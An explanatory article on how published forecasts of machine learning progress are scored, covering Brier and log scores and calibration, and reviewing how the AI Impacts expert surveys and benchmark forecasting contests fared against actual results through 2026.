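# Accuracy of published forecasts about progress in machine learning research

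## What a forecast of a research result is and how it is scored

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets better at a task by training on data instead of following rules a person wrote. For years, people have published forecasts of its progress in surveys of researchers, tournaments among amateur and professional forecasters, interviews with company heads, and blog posts about what will happen by the end of the year. The dates for many of those forecasts have now passed. Scoring a forecast requires a statement precise enough to compare with what happened and a rule for turning that comparison into a number.

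Most of the forecasts concern a milestone, which is a research result with an identifiable date, such as a win in a competition or a score of 90 per cent on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The state of the art is the best published score on a benchmark at a given date.

### Four ways to state a forecast

A forecast can give the probability of a result by a set date, or the date by which the result reaches a set probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey of machine learning researchers, used both forms. One asked how likely it was that a milestone would be "achieved and made public" within one, five and ten years, and the other asked how many years would pass before the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future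 of AI*, used the same three probabilities but usually set the dates 10, 20 and 50 years out. They counted a task as achieved once it was "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. A result can be feasible long before anyone publishes it, so two forecasts about the same task may be about different dates.

Either version yields points on a single curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each respondent's three points and then averaged the curves. The year in a headline such as "experts expect this by 2032" is normally the one in which such an averaged curve crosses 50 per cent, so the respondents, taken together, still gave even odds that the result would come later.

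A forecaster can also predict a benchmark score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked panellists to predict the state-of-the-art score on the hard portion of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and at the end of 2030. If someone predicts 20 per cent and the result is 35 per cent, the error is 15 percentage points. A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast the same questions, records this by asking for a probability distribution over the possible values.

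Some forecasts are made in words. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements with verdicts attached, includes a commenter's claim that within six months one line of research would produce a small language model at the level of "a model like GPT-4", with effectively no limit on how much text it could take in. The verdict was "False". That seems fair, but it's hard to say what would have made the claim true, because the commenter didn't specify how small the model had to be or which tests it would be judged on. Anyone can check another entry, "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year", because it includes a benchmark, a score and a deadline. The best score on record was 37.2 per cent. Neither prediction includes a probability, so someone who was 55 per cent sure gets the same "False" as someone who was certain.

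### Resolution and horizon

Resolving a forecast question means deciding, under stated criteria, what its outcome was. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question too vague to resolve, and prefers one about the country's score in a named report for a named year. The platform resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when events make one of its assumptions false. Neither kind counts toward anyone's score, so a track record covers only questions with a clear outcome.

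The horizon is the time between making a forecast and its resolution. An 80 per cent forecast is much harder to make well five years before a competition closes than in the final week. Platforms that let people revise their forecasts have to decide how much each version counts. Metaculus averages over time, so if a first forecast stands for one day and its replacement for two, the replacement gets two thirds of the weight.

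A milestone question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve Yes in any year until then, but No only at the end. If someone checks a batch of such questions in 2027, all the resolved ones will therefore be Yes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes how forecasters could exploit this asymmetry by starting near 100 per cent, because any early resolution will be Yes, and lowering their forecast later. The platform prevents this by still counting the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close, with a score of zero for those days.

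### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score. Code the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, square it, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means that the forecaster was certain and wrong every time. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.5² = 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better to do the same. Someone who picks probabilities at random, evenly between 0 and 1, does worse, with an average score of about 0.33, because the average of p² over that range is one third.

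The measure comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by issuing whatever forecast would score well instead of what they believed. Brier's formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, such as rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. *A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, shows that for yes-or-no events the result is always exactly twice that of the simpler version, which runs from 0 to 1. Both scales are still in use, so a Brier score of 0.4 is ambiguous unless the scale is given. The figures here use the 0-to-1 scale.

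Why does the formula discourage gaming? Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but states p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, and it vanishes when p equals q. An honest forecast therefore has a better expected score than any other. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. Plausible-looking rules can lack it. Metaculus gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability the forecaster placed on what happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17 per cent scores 0.72 on average, while a false answer of 5 per cent scores 0.80.

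The remaining term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the question itself. It is 0.25 when the chance is 50 per cent, 0.21 at 30 or 70 per cent, and 0.09 at 10 or 90 per cent. A forecaster with perfect probabilities will therefore still score near 0.25 on a set of questions whose chances were close to even. For the same reason, two Brier scores are directly comparable only if they come from the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn more generally that scores from different sets of questions reflect both the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the forecasters.

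### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

A higher log score is better, and the best possible value is 0. Always saying 50 per cent gives about −0.69. Like the Brier score, the log score is strictly proper, and the two differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Raising a forecast from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than 0.01 to the log score if the event happens, but lowers it from −4.6 to −6.9 if the event does not. A forecaster who gives 0 per cent to an event that happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast later. Some writers, including the University of Virginia Library, flip the sign so that lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature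 on scoring rules uses both directions.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for three milestones, and only the first arrives by its deadline.

| Milestone | Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap | Log score | Probability minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.36 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.92 | +0.60 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | −0.50 | +0.23 |

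A Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of −0.50 are both better than the scores from forecasting 50 per cent every time. If the forecast for C had been 99 per cent instead of 60, the Brier score would have risen to 0.37 and the log score would have fallen to −1.73, both much worse than forecasting 50 per cent every time. Because one overconfident forecast out of three can make this much difference, a score from a handful of questions is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy.

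When the answer is a date or a benchmark score instead of a yes or no, the log score is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. That height can exceed 1, so the score can be positive. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that examined Metaculus forecasts, interpreted a score above zero as better than spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range. Because the log score depends only on the curve's height at the true value, it gives no credit for probability placed on nearby values. The continuous ranked probability score does give such credit, because it averages the Brier scores for the yes-or-no questions of whether the result falls below each possible value in the range.

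### Calibration and direction of error

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy should happen. Calibration also applies to forecasts given as dates. If a forecaster names the year by which each of many milestones has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, about half should arrive by those years, and about a tenth by the years given 10 per cent. A single milestone that arrives before its 50 per cent year does not show that the forecast was wrong, because about half should.

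To measure calibration, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) sorts forecasts into ten bins by probability and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The paper reports it alongside the Brier score because a forecaster who separates the events that happen from those that don't can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident. Measuring calibration takes many questions, because with twenty forecasts at 70 per cent, luck alone will commonly move the observed share by ten points in either direction.

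Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. Suppose thirty of a hundred milestones arrive on time. One forecaster gives every milestone a 30 per cent chance. Another gives 90 per cent to twenty milestones, of which eighteen arrive on time, and 15 per cent to the other eighty, of which twelve do. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first gives no indication of which milestones to prepare for. The second gets a better Brier score, 0.12 compared with 0.21. Gneiting and Raftery use the word sharpness for how far forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes, which is what the first forecaster lacks. Weather forecasts that repeat the long-run average for the season have the same defect, and Brier had already remarked that the most useful forecasts are generally at the extremes of the scale.

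Squaring the gap removes its sign, which matters for research progress because it shows the direction of error, or whether forecasts tend to expect progress too early or too late. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measures direction as the average of probability minus outcome, which is the last column of the table above. The +0.23 there means that the forecaster expected more to happen by the deadlines than did happen, and so expected progress too early. The sign reverses for dates, where forecast year minus actual year is positive when the forecast was too late, and for questions worded so that Yes means slow progress. An average near zero is only weak evidence of accuracy, because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

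### Learning with and without labels

One family of forecasts, about machines learning well without human labels, needs some vocabulary of its own.

In supervised learning, a program trains on examples to which people have attached the right answer, called a label, such as "dog" for a photograph or "favourable" for a film review. The program predicts an answer, compares it with the label, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The program might group photographs that look alike, or articles that share vocabulary, without being given categories.

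Self-supervised learning also does without human labels, but the program still makes a guess and compares it with an answer, which comes from the data. For text, the program can learn to predict a word removed from "She unlocked the door with her key", because the original sentence contains the answer. For images, it can learn to restore the colours of a photograph that has been turned grey. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, by Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues, used this colouring task and a jigsaw, in which the program sees nine shuffled squares of an image and has to work out how they were shuffled. Nine squares allow 362,880 arrangements, so in practice the program chooses from a fixed list of, for example, 2,000. Many writers call both kinds of label-free learning "unsupervised", which matters when judging whether an old prediction about unsupervised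 learning came true.

The colouring task is useful mainly for what a program learns by doing it. A program that can tell that a lawn should be green and a fire engine red has learned something about lawns and fire engines, and that knowledge may help with other tasks. This is the reason for pretraining, a first, general round of training whose result is then adapted to particular tasks. Practitioners can leave the pretrained program unchanged and train a small classifier on top of it, or they can adjust the whole program, which they call fine-tuning. Pretraining doesn't have to be self-supervised. For years, the standard first round in image work was supervised, using the labelled photographs in a collection called ImageNet. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels in the first round, but adapting the program usually still requires some. A prediction that labels will disappear could therefore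 be about either stage.

Learning without labels is attractive mostly because labelling is expensive. The widely used version of ImageNet has 1.28 million images. If a person needed ten seconds for each (an assumed figure, and a low one if the labels are checked), labelling them would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. At the same pace, a hundred million images, the size of the largest set that Goyal and colleagues used in their 2019 paper, would take more than 150 years. Medical scans are more expensive to label because a doctor has to do it. Goyal and colleagues also described labelled data as a bottleneck because performance rose only with the logarithm of the amount, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of labels. Unlabelled photographs and text were already available in enormous quantities for very little money. A method that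 learned as well from them would remove the largest human expense in training, so researchers had good reason to forecast when one would arrive.

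## Deciding whether a predicted result has been reached

Forecasting platforms resolve their own questions, but nobody has to check the forecasts that researchers give in surveys. To measure a survey's accuracy, someone must judge whether machines can now do each task in the survey. A few doubtful judgments can determine whether the respondents seem well informed.

### The 2016 survey and the word "feasible"

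The longest-running series of surveys of machine learning researchers began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 responded. Anyone can now check the part of the survey that covers 32 narrow tasks, which range from folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant to proving new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the series, gives the full wording in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

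Each respondent saw four of the tasks, picked at random. Some estimated the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Between 24 and 52 people considered each task, so if they were split evenly between the two question types, a typical median comes from about 20 people.

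A task was "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, and respondents were instructed, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." A feasible task may therefore take a laboratory up to a year, and laboratories may never attempt it.

One of the survey's tasks was to play new levels of Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, better than the best humans. If no machine has managed it, the game may be hard for machines, or no large laboratory may have thought it worth a year's work. The same doubt applies to running a five-kilometre race on two robot legs and assembling any LEGO set. A task may be feasible even if nobody has publicly achieved it, so anyone who scores the survey by public results will tend to count too few tasks as feasible.

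The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* avoided this difficulty by asking about results made public. But it also changed many other questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, so most of the 2016 tasks can't be tracked through it.

### Scoring the first five and a half years

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Patrick Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He counted a task as met if some system had publicly done it. To allow a year for a feasible task to actually be done, he compared the results with the experts' forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He used only the forecasts given as dates, because the other version of the question asked about horizons of ten years or more, which had not yet passed.

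He judged that machines had done 10 of the 32 tasks. These were grouping images into classes the system had not seen before, building a new view of a scene from a video, transcribing speech, sorting long lists, writing simple Python code, three kinds of question answering, explaining moves in a computer game, and winning at poker. To find how many the experts had expected, he sorted the forecasts into bands, gave each band a typical probability, and added them up:

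4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9

The experts were almost exactly right about the number of tasks. The first version of the post gave their Brier score as 0.19. A correction two days later changed it to 0.21, after a change of judgment on two tasks, explaining game moves and beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2.

The correction removed StarCraft from the list of completed tasks and added explaining moves, so the total stayed at ten. Going by the published medians, the StarCraft forecast counted as 50 per cent at 5.5 years. Its squared gap is 0.25 whether or not the task is ruled complete, so that change did not affect the experts' score. The forecast for explaining moves counted as 10 per cent, so ruling that machines could do it raised the squared gap from 0.01 to 0.81. Spread over 32 tasks, the extra 0.80 adds 0.025 to the average.

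He also calculated what the experts would have scored if all their dates had been later or sooner by the same factor.

| Dates used | Brier score, first version | Brier score, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Levermore took this as modest evidence for trusting the experts' remaining dates over much earlier or later ones. The experts' overall bias toward early or late dates does seem small. But that result depends on how he interpolated between the dates they gave, and on his judgments about whether the predicted results had been reached.

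#### Reading a forecast between two dates

The experts named years for 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and 5.5 years usually fell somewhere in between. Levermore rounded down to the nearest percentage given, or up to 10 if the first date had not arrived. For writing a readable Python program to carry out a simple procedure such as sorting a list, the medians were 10 per cent at 3 years and 50 per cent at 10 years. He therefore used 10 per cent. A straight line between the two points gives

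10 + 40 × (5.5 − 3) / (10 − 3) ≈ 24 per cent

Machines had done this task, so the squared gap is 0.81 with rounding and about 0.57 with the line. The line is also an assumption. If equal ratios of time count as equal steps, so that going from 3 years to 6 is as far as from 5 to 10, the probability is 30 per cent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement.

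Levermore thought that rounding down was unfair to the experts. The rounded forecasts add up to only about seven tasks, whereas interpolating with straight lines through the medians (starting from zero in 2016) gives about nine. But the Brier score hardly changes, coming to 0.22 with interpolation and Levermore's own rulings. Interpolation improves the experts' scores on tasks that machines had done and worsens them on the rest. For Angry Birds, it raises the forecast from 50 to 80 per cent.

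#### How much depends on the rulings

He acknowledged that his rulings were subjective and gave a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 15 completed tasks. That range is wide, given that reversing a single ruling can change the score by 0.025. If the disputed rulings all concerned tasks with forecasts of 10 per cent, the score would be about 0.14 with seven tasks completed, which is good. With fifteen completed, it would be about 0.34, which is clearly worse than forecasting 50 per cent every time.

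One such dispute was over whether machines had written a school history essay that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Levermore ruled that they had not, because he could find no complete ChatGPT essay that had earned high marks. A reader of the post then had ChatGPT write about the survey's example topic, whaling and the industrial revolution, and gave the essay to a history teacher, who graded it 5 out of 9, a solid pass. Levermore later said that GPT-4, released that March, probably met the criteria, and that its abilities had probably been in place by February.

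Another reason for caution about the 0.21 is that someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 28 per cent chance, would have scored 0.22. The score is therefore good evidence that the experts judged the overall pace correctly, but weak evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore tested their ordering by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks, which gave 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles, using his rounded forecasts, is about 0.27. The experts' ordering had some value, but less than his single shuffle suggests.

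### "Just right", and then much too late

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the year that the experts had given for a 50 per cent chance of a machine doing each task with the year in which one first did it. By his count, the experts were too early on six tasks and too late on six. Only Angry Birds had passed the date by which they were 90 per cent sure a machine would do it. He first concluded that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". His comparison isn't much of an independent check on Levermore, because Alexander's list of completed tasks is the same ten plus the history essay.

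Alexander's doubts came from the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents and almost identical questions, including those about tasks that machines had already done. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet respondents gave 2027 as the year by which a machine would have an even chance of playing well enough to win the World Series. They gave 2025 for grouping images into new classes and for writing the simple Python program, though Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

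Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the tasks as harder than they were. Alexander tested this explanation with the tasks that ChatGPT completed about three months after the survey closed, of which he and two other judges counted five. Respondents had predicted that these were four to ten years away. Nobody had done them in public when the survey ran, so respondents had no such reason to read them as harder. The tasks were also feasible at the time by the survey's definition, because a laboratory finished them well within a year.

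Nine tasks arrived before the 2022 respondents expected, and none arrived on time or late. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the respondents had given them even a 10 per cent chance of arriving. Some of this imbalance comes from checking so early, because a check in 2023 can show that a forecast for 2027 was too late but not that it was right or too early. Early checking doesn't account for the eight, however, because only about a tenth of all the tasks should have arrived that soon if the forecasts had been well calibrated.

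Alexander suggests that similar people, given the same questions, did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because many of them chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the date of the survey. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the old date and keeping the old number of years. The 2016 answers fit this account well, as 15 of the 32 medians are exactly ten years. People who habitually say "five to ten years" score well if the tasks happen to take that long, and badly if the tasks are months away.

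Mathematics is an exception. Respondents in 2016 predicted that AI would prove publishable theorems in 2066 and match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for university students, in 2051. Respondents in 2022 predicted 2037 and 2027. Researchers had evidently moved their forecasts for these two tasks in the right direction.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

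A group that believes a task has an even chance of being feasible in ten years should answer "ten years" when asked for the date and "50 per cent" when asked for the ten-year probability. Respondents to the 2016 survey each got one version of the question at random, so large differences between the answers would have to come from the wording or chance.

People who gave dates thought machines would have an even chance of producing a song good enough to reach the US top forty in ten years, at the median. People who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 27.5 per cent. The gap was larger for telephone banking, where one group gave machines a 90 per cent chance of matching human operators within ten years and the other group gave them 40 per cent.

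AI Impacts reports that people "consistently" give later forecasts when they state probabilities than when they state dates. The pattern is strong on the narrow tasks but has exceptions. For the 15 tasks with a median date of exactly ten years, the ten-year probabilities should all be near 50 per cent. Seven are lower, five are exactly 50 and three are higher, and the average is 42. For the nine tasks that one group considered at least 90 per cent likely within ten years, the other group's average was 57 per cent. Over all 32 tasks, the dates imply that about 18 would be feasible by the middle of 2026, while the probabilities imply about 13.

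Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence on which version is more accurate, so they averaged the two to build the curves in their 2017 paper. The average for the top-forty song reached 50 per cent after 11.4 years, in late 2027. A writer could therefore cite the same survey as evidence that researchers expected an AI hit by 2026, expected one by 2027, or thought one fairly unlikely before 2026.

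Small changes in the event described can matter even more. The survey asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second event should not come later than the first. The averaged forecasts reached a 50 per cent probability after 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. In the 2023 survey the gap was still 69 years, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites as a weakness of expert surveys. Nobody can check those dates yet, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one while reading the question, which is a reason to be careful with their answers about narrower tasks too.

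### The ten-year forecasts in 2026

The 2016 respondents took the survey in May and June, so the period covered by their ten-year probabilities ended in the same months of 2026. The table lists ten of the tasks, with years of completion taken from Alexander.

| Task | Chance within ten years | Year given for a 50 per cent chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds better than the best humans | 90% | 2020 | Not done by 2023 |
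| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | 2019 | Done, 2019 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 65% | 2026 | Done, 2022 |
| Simple, readable Python code | 50% | 2026 | Done, 2021 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 30% | 2026 | Done, 2022 |
| Top-forty song | 27.5% | 2026 | Probably feasible |
| Recognise an object from one labelled image | 25% | 2024 | Depends on the test |
| School history essay with high grades | 25% | 2023 | Done, 2023 |
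| Publishable new theorems | 5% | 2066 | Largely feasible |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | 2051 | Very probably feasible |

"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, was a breakout hit in 2026. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) reports that an executive at the company Treblo seemed to confirm in early August that AI had generated the song. The survey's task requires a place in the top forty, so entering the Hot 100 isn't enough by itself. The system must also produce the complete song as an audio file, but this requirement leaves open how much a performer or producer may change afterwards.

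Both points matter less if the question is whether a top-forty song was feasible. A system that can make a Hot 100 hit is close to one that can make a top-forty hit, and on Levermore's reading of the definition a laboratory would have until mid-2027 to make the remaining improvement. It therefore seems better to resolve the question as yes. The squared difference between forecast and outcome is then 0.53 for the people who said 27.5 per cent, and 0.25 for those whose median date implied a probability of 50 per cent.

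One task in the survey was to see a single labelled picture of a new object and then recognise that object in real scenes as well as a typical person could. The survey's example was a platypus. Alexander still listed the task as not done in 2023. Judging it today requires finding an object that is new to the system, which was hardly a problem in 2016. Developers now train image systems on enormous collections of pictures from the web, so a system that recognises a platypus may be relying on the thousands it saw in training.

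The survey allowed training on labelled images of other objects, so large-scale pretraining is allowed. A fair test would need objects that nobody had photographed before training ended, such as newly made toys, and a group of people taking the same test for comparison. The survey's wording specifies neither, so two careful judges could disagree about whether the result has been reached. A forecast of 25 per cent has a squared error of 0.56 if it has been reached and 0.06 if it has not.

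Respondents thought the two mathematics tasks were among the least likely of all. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who called it "arguably the best known problem" in its branch of geometry. The result easily meets the "publishable" requirement of the theorem-proving task. That task also required the machine to produce such results "routinely", which the results of the following months support, and to come up with the theorems itself. The conjecture doesn't meet this last condition because a person proposed it in 1946, so a strict judge could still decline to count the task as achieved.

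The Putnam competition uses problems with known solutions. A laboratory whose system can settle decades-old open questions could very probably train one within a year to match the best students, and "feasible" requires only that. If either of these two tasks is judged feasible, its forecast gets a squared error of 0.90, almost the worst possible score.

The respondents' most confident ten-year forecast was that a machine would beat the best human players at Angry Birds. If no machine has yet done so, a judge who scores by public results will count the forecast as a bad miss. A judge who scores by whether the result is "feasible" has to ask whether a leading laboratory could achieve it with a year of effort, which would be hard to rule out.

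Alexander's eleven completed tasks and the two mathematics tasks make 13, which already equals the number implied by the ten-year probabilities. Any of the other 19 tasks that were feasible by mid-2026 would raise the total, and five would bring it to the 18 implied by the dates. Nine of the 19 involve games or robots, where Levermore found slower progress than the experts had expected, and eight involve language, speech or songs. So the people who gave probabilities were probably too cautious about the number of tasks, and the people who gave dates may have been about right.

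Neither group accurately predicted which tasks AI would achieve first. They gave Angry Birds a 90 per cent chance and laundry 55 per cent, but theorems and the Putnam 5 per cent each.

### Famous open problems in mathematics

Later surveys included a harder mathematical task, solving a long-standing problem like the seven on the Millennium Prize list, which was announced in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each. VentureBeat reported that respondents to the 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues ran with 2,778 researchers, gave this an even chance of happening by 2050, 27 years away. They expected publishable theorems in 22 years. All but four of the survey's 39 tasks had dates within ten years, so respondents saw research mathematics as unusually distant.

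AI Impacts carried out the next survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. That was about four years later than the date from the previous survey, taken roughly a year earlier. Part of the change may be noise or a difference in how people combined the answers, but there is no sign that researchers had brought the date closer.

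AI then solved famous open problems within two years. The unit distance result in May 2026 was followed in July by a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems, several of broad interest across mathematics. Todd writes that in September AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

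The resolution date depends on what "like a Millennium problem" means. If any famous open problem counts, the date is May 2026. If the problem must be on the official list, it is September, provided the Navier–Stokes solution proves correct. This four-month difference is trivial compared with an error of nearly 28 years. The definition of "feasible" in the earlier surveys would give an even earlier date, because a laboratory that finished a result in September 2026 may have been able to produce it up to a year before.

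A median date of 2054 did leave room for an early surprise. How much room depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the chance of success had been the same in every year, given no success before. An even chance after 30 years then implies a chance of

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 4 per cent

in the 21 months between the survey and the Navier–Stokes result. If that solution holds up, a forecast of 4 per cent would have earned a Brier score of 0.92 and a log score of −3.2. A curve that allowed for faster progress later on, which many researchers would have thought more realistic, would put even less than 4 per cent on the first 21 months. One event can't show that a whole set of forecasts is badly calibrated. This one came alongside other mathematical results that the same community had also expected decades later, and the shared error is hard to put down to bad luck.

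Other forecasters did somewhat better, partly because they answered an easier question, which counted help from AI as well as a solution by AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That figure is not directly comparable with the researchers' median date of 2054, but it implies an even-odds date before 2040, at least 14 years earlier than theirs.

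Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, on which AI was already improving fast, and problems that need a new idea. He could not have learned the size of the gap from the test results available at the time, because every problem in those tests already had an answer.

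## Whether forecasts came too late or too early

The researchers who forecast that famous mathematical proofs were decades away set their dates much too late. That doesn't settle whether forecasts are usually too late, because a forecast that something will happen in 2050 can be proved too late as soon as it happens, but can't be proved too early until 2050. Forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed day are a fairer test, because that day's best score can reveal an error in either direction.

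### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two test how well programs recognise events in short videos and classify pictures altered to fool them. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy.

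| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals. On altered pictures, the forecasters expected slightly too much.

Nearly all of the error in the MATH forecast came from one system, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7 per cent to 50. Its developers published the result on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. Over a longer period the forecasts were more clearly too low, since the forecasters had expected 21 per cent in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Steinhardt had found even that predicted rise surprisingly fast. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) recalls that the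 experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

A forecast by Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, was also too slow. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for four years later. This forecast had neither of two problems that may have affected the others. Their prizes came to about $20 per person per question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard, and Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be.

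The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the result of 69.6 per cent fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and slightly underestimated it on MMLU, where the result fell at the 66th. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did and that Hypermind did worst. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU that July was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2. The MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's range.

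His small overestimate on MATH also depends on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the record score described another method that scored about ten points higher, but that method's training data broke the rules. If its score had counted, his forecast would probably have been too low.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent in one year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants deliberated in four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other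 people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four concerned AI performance on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for the world's best school students). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

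| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

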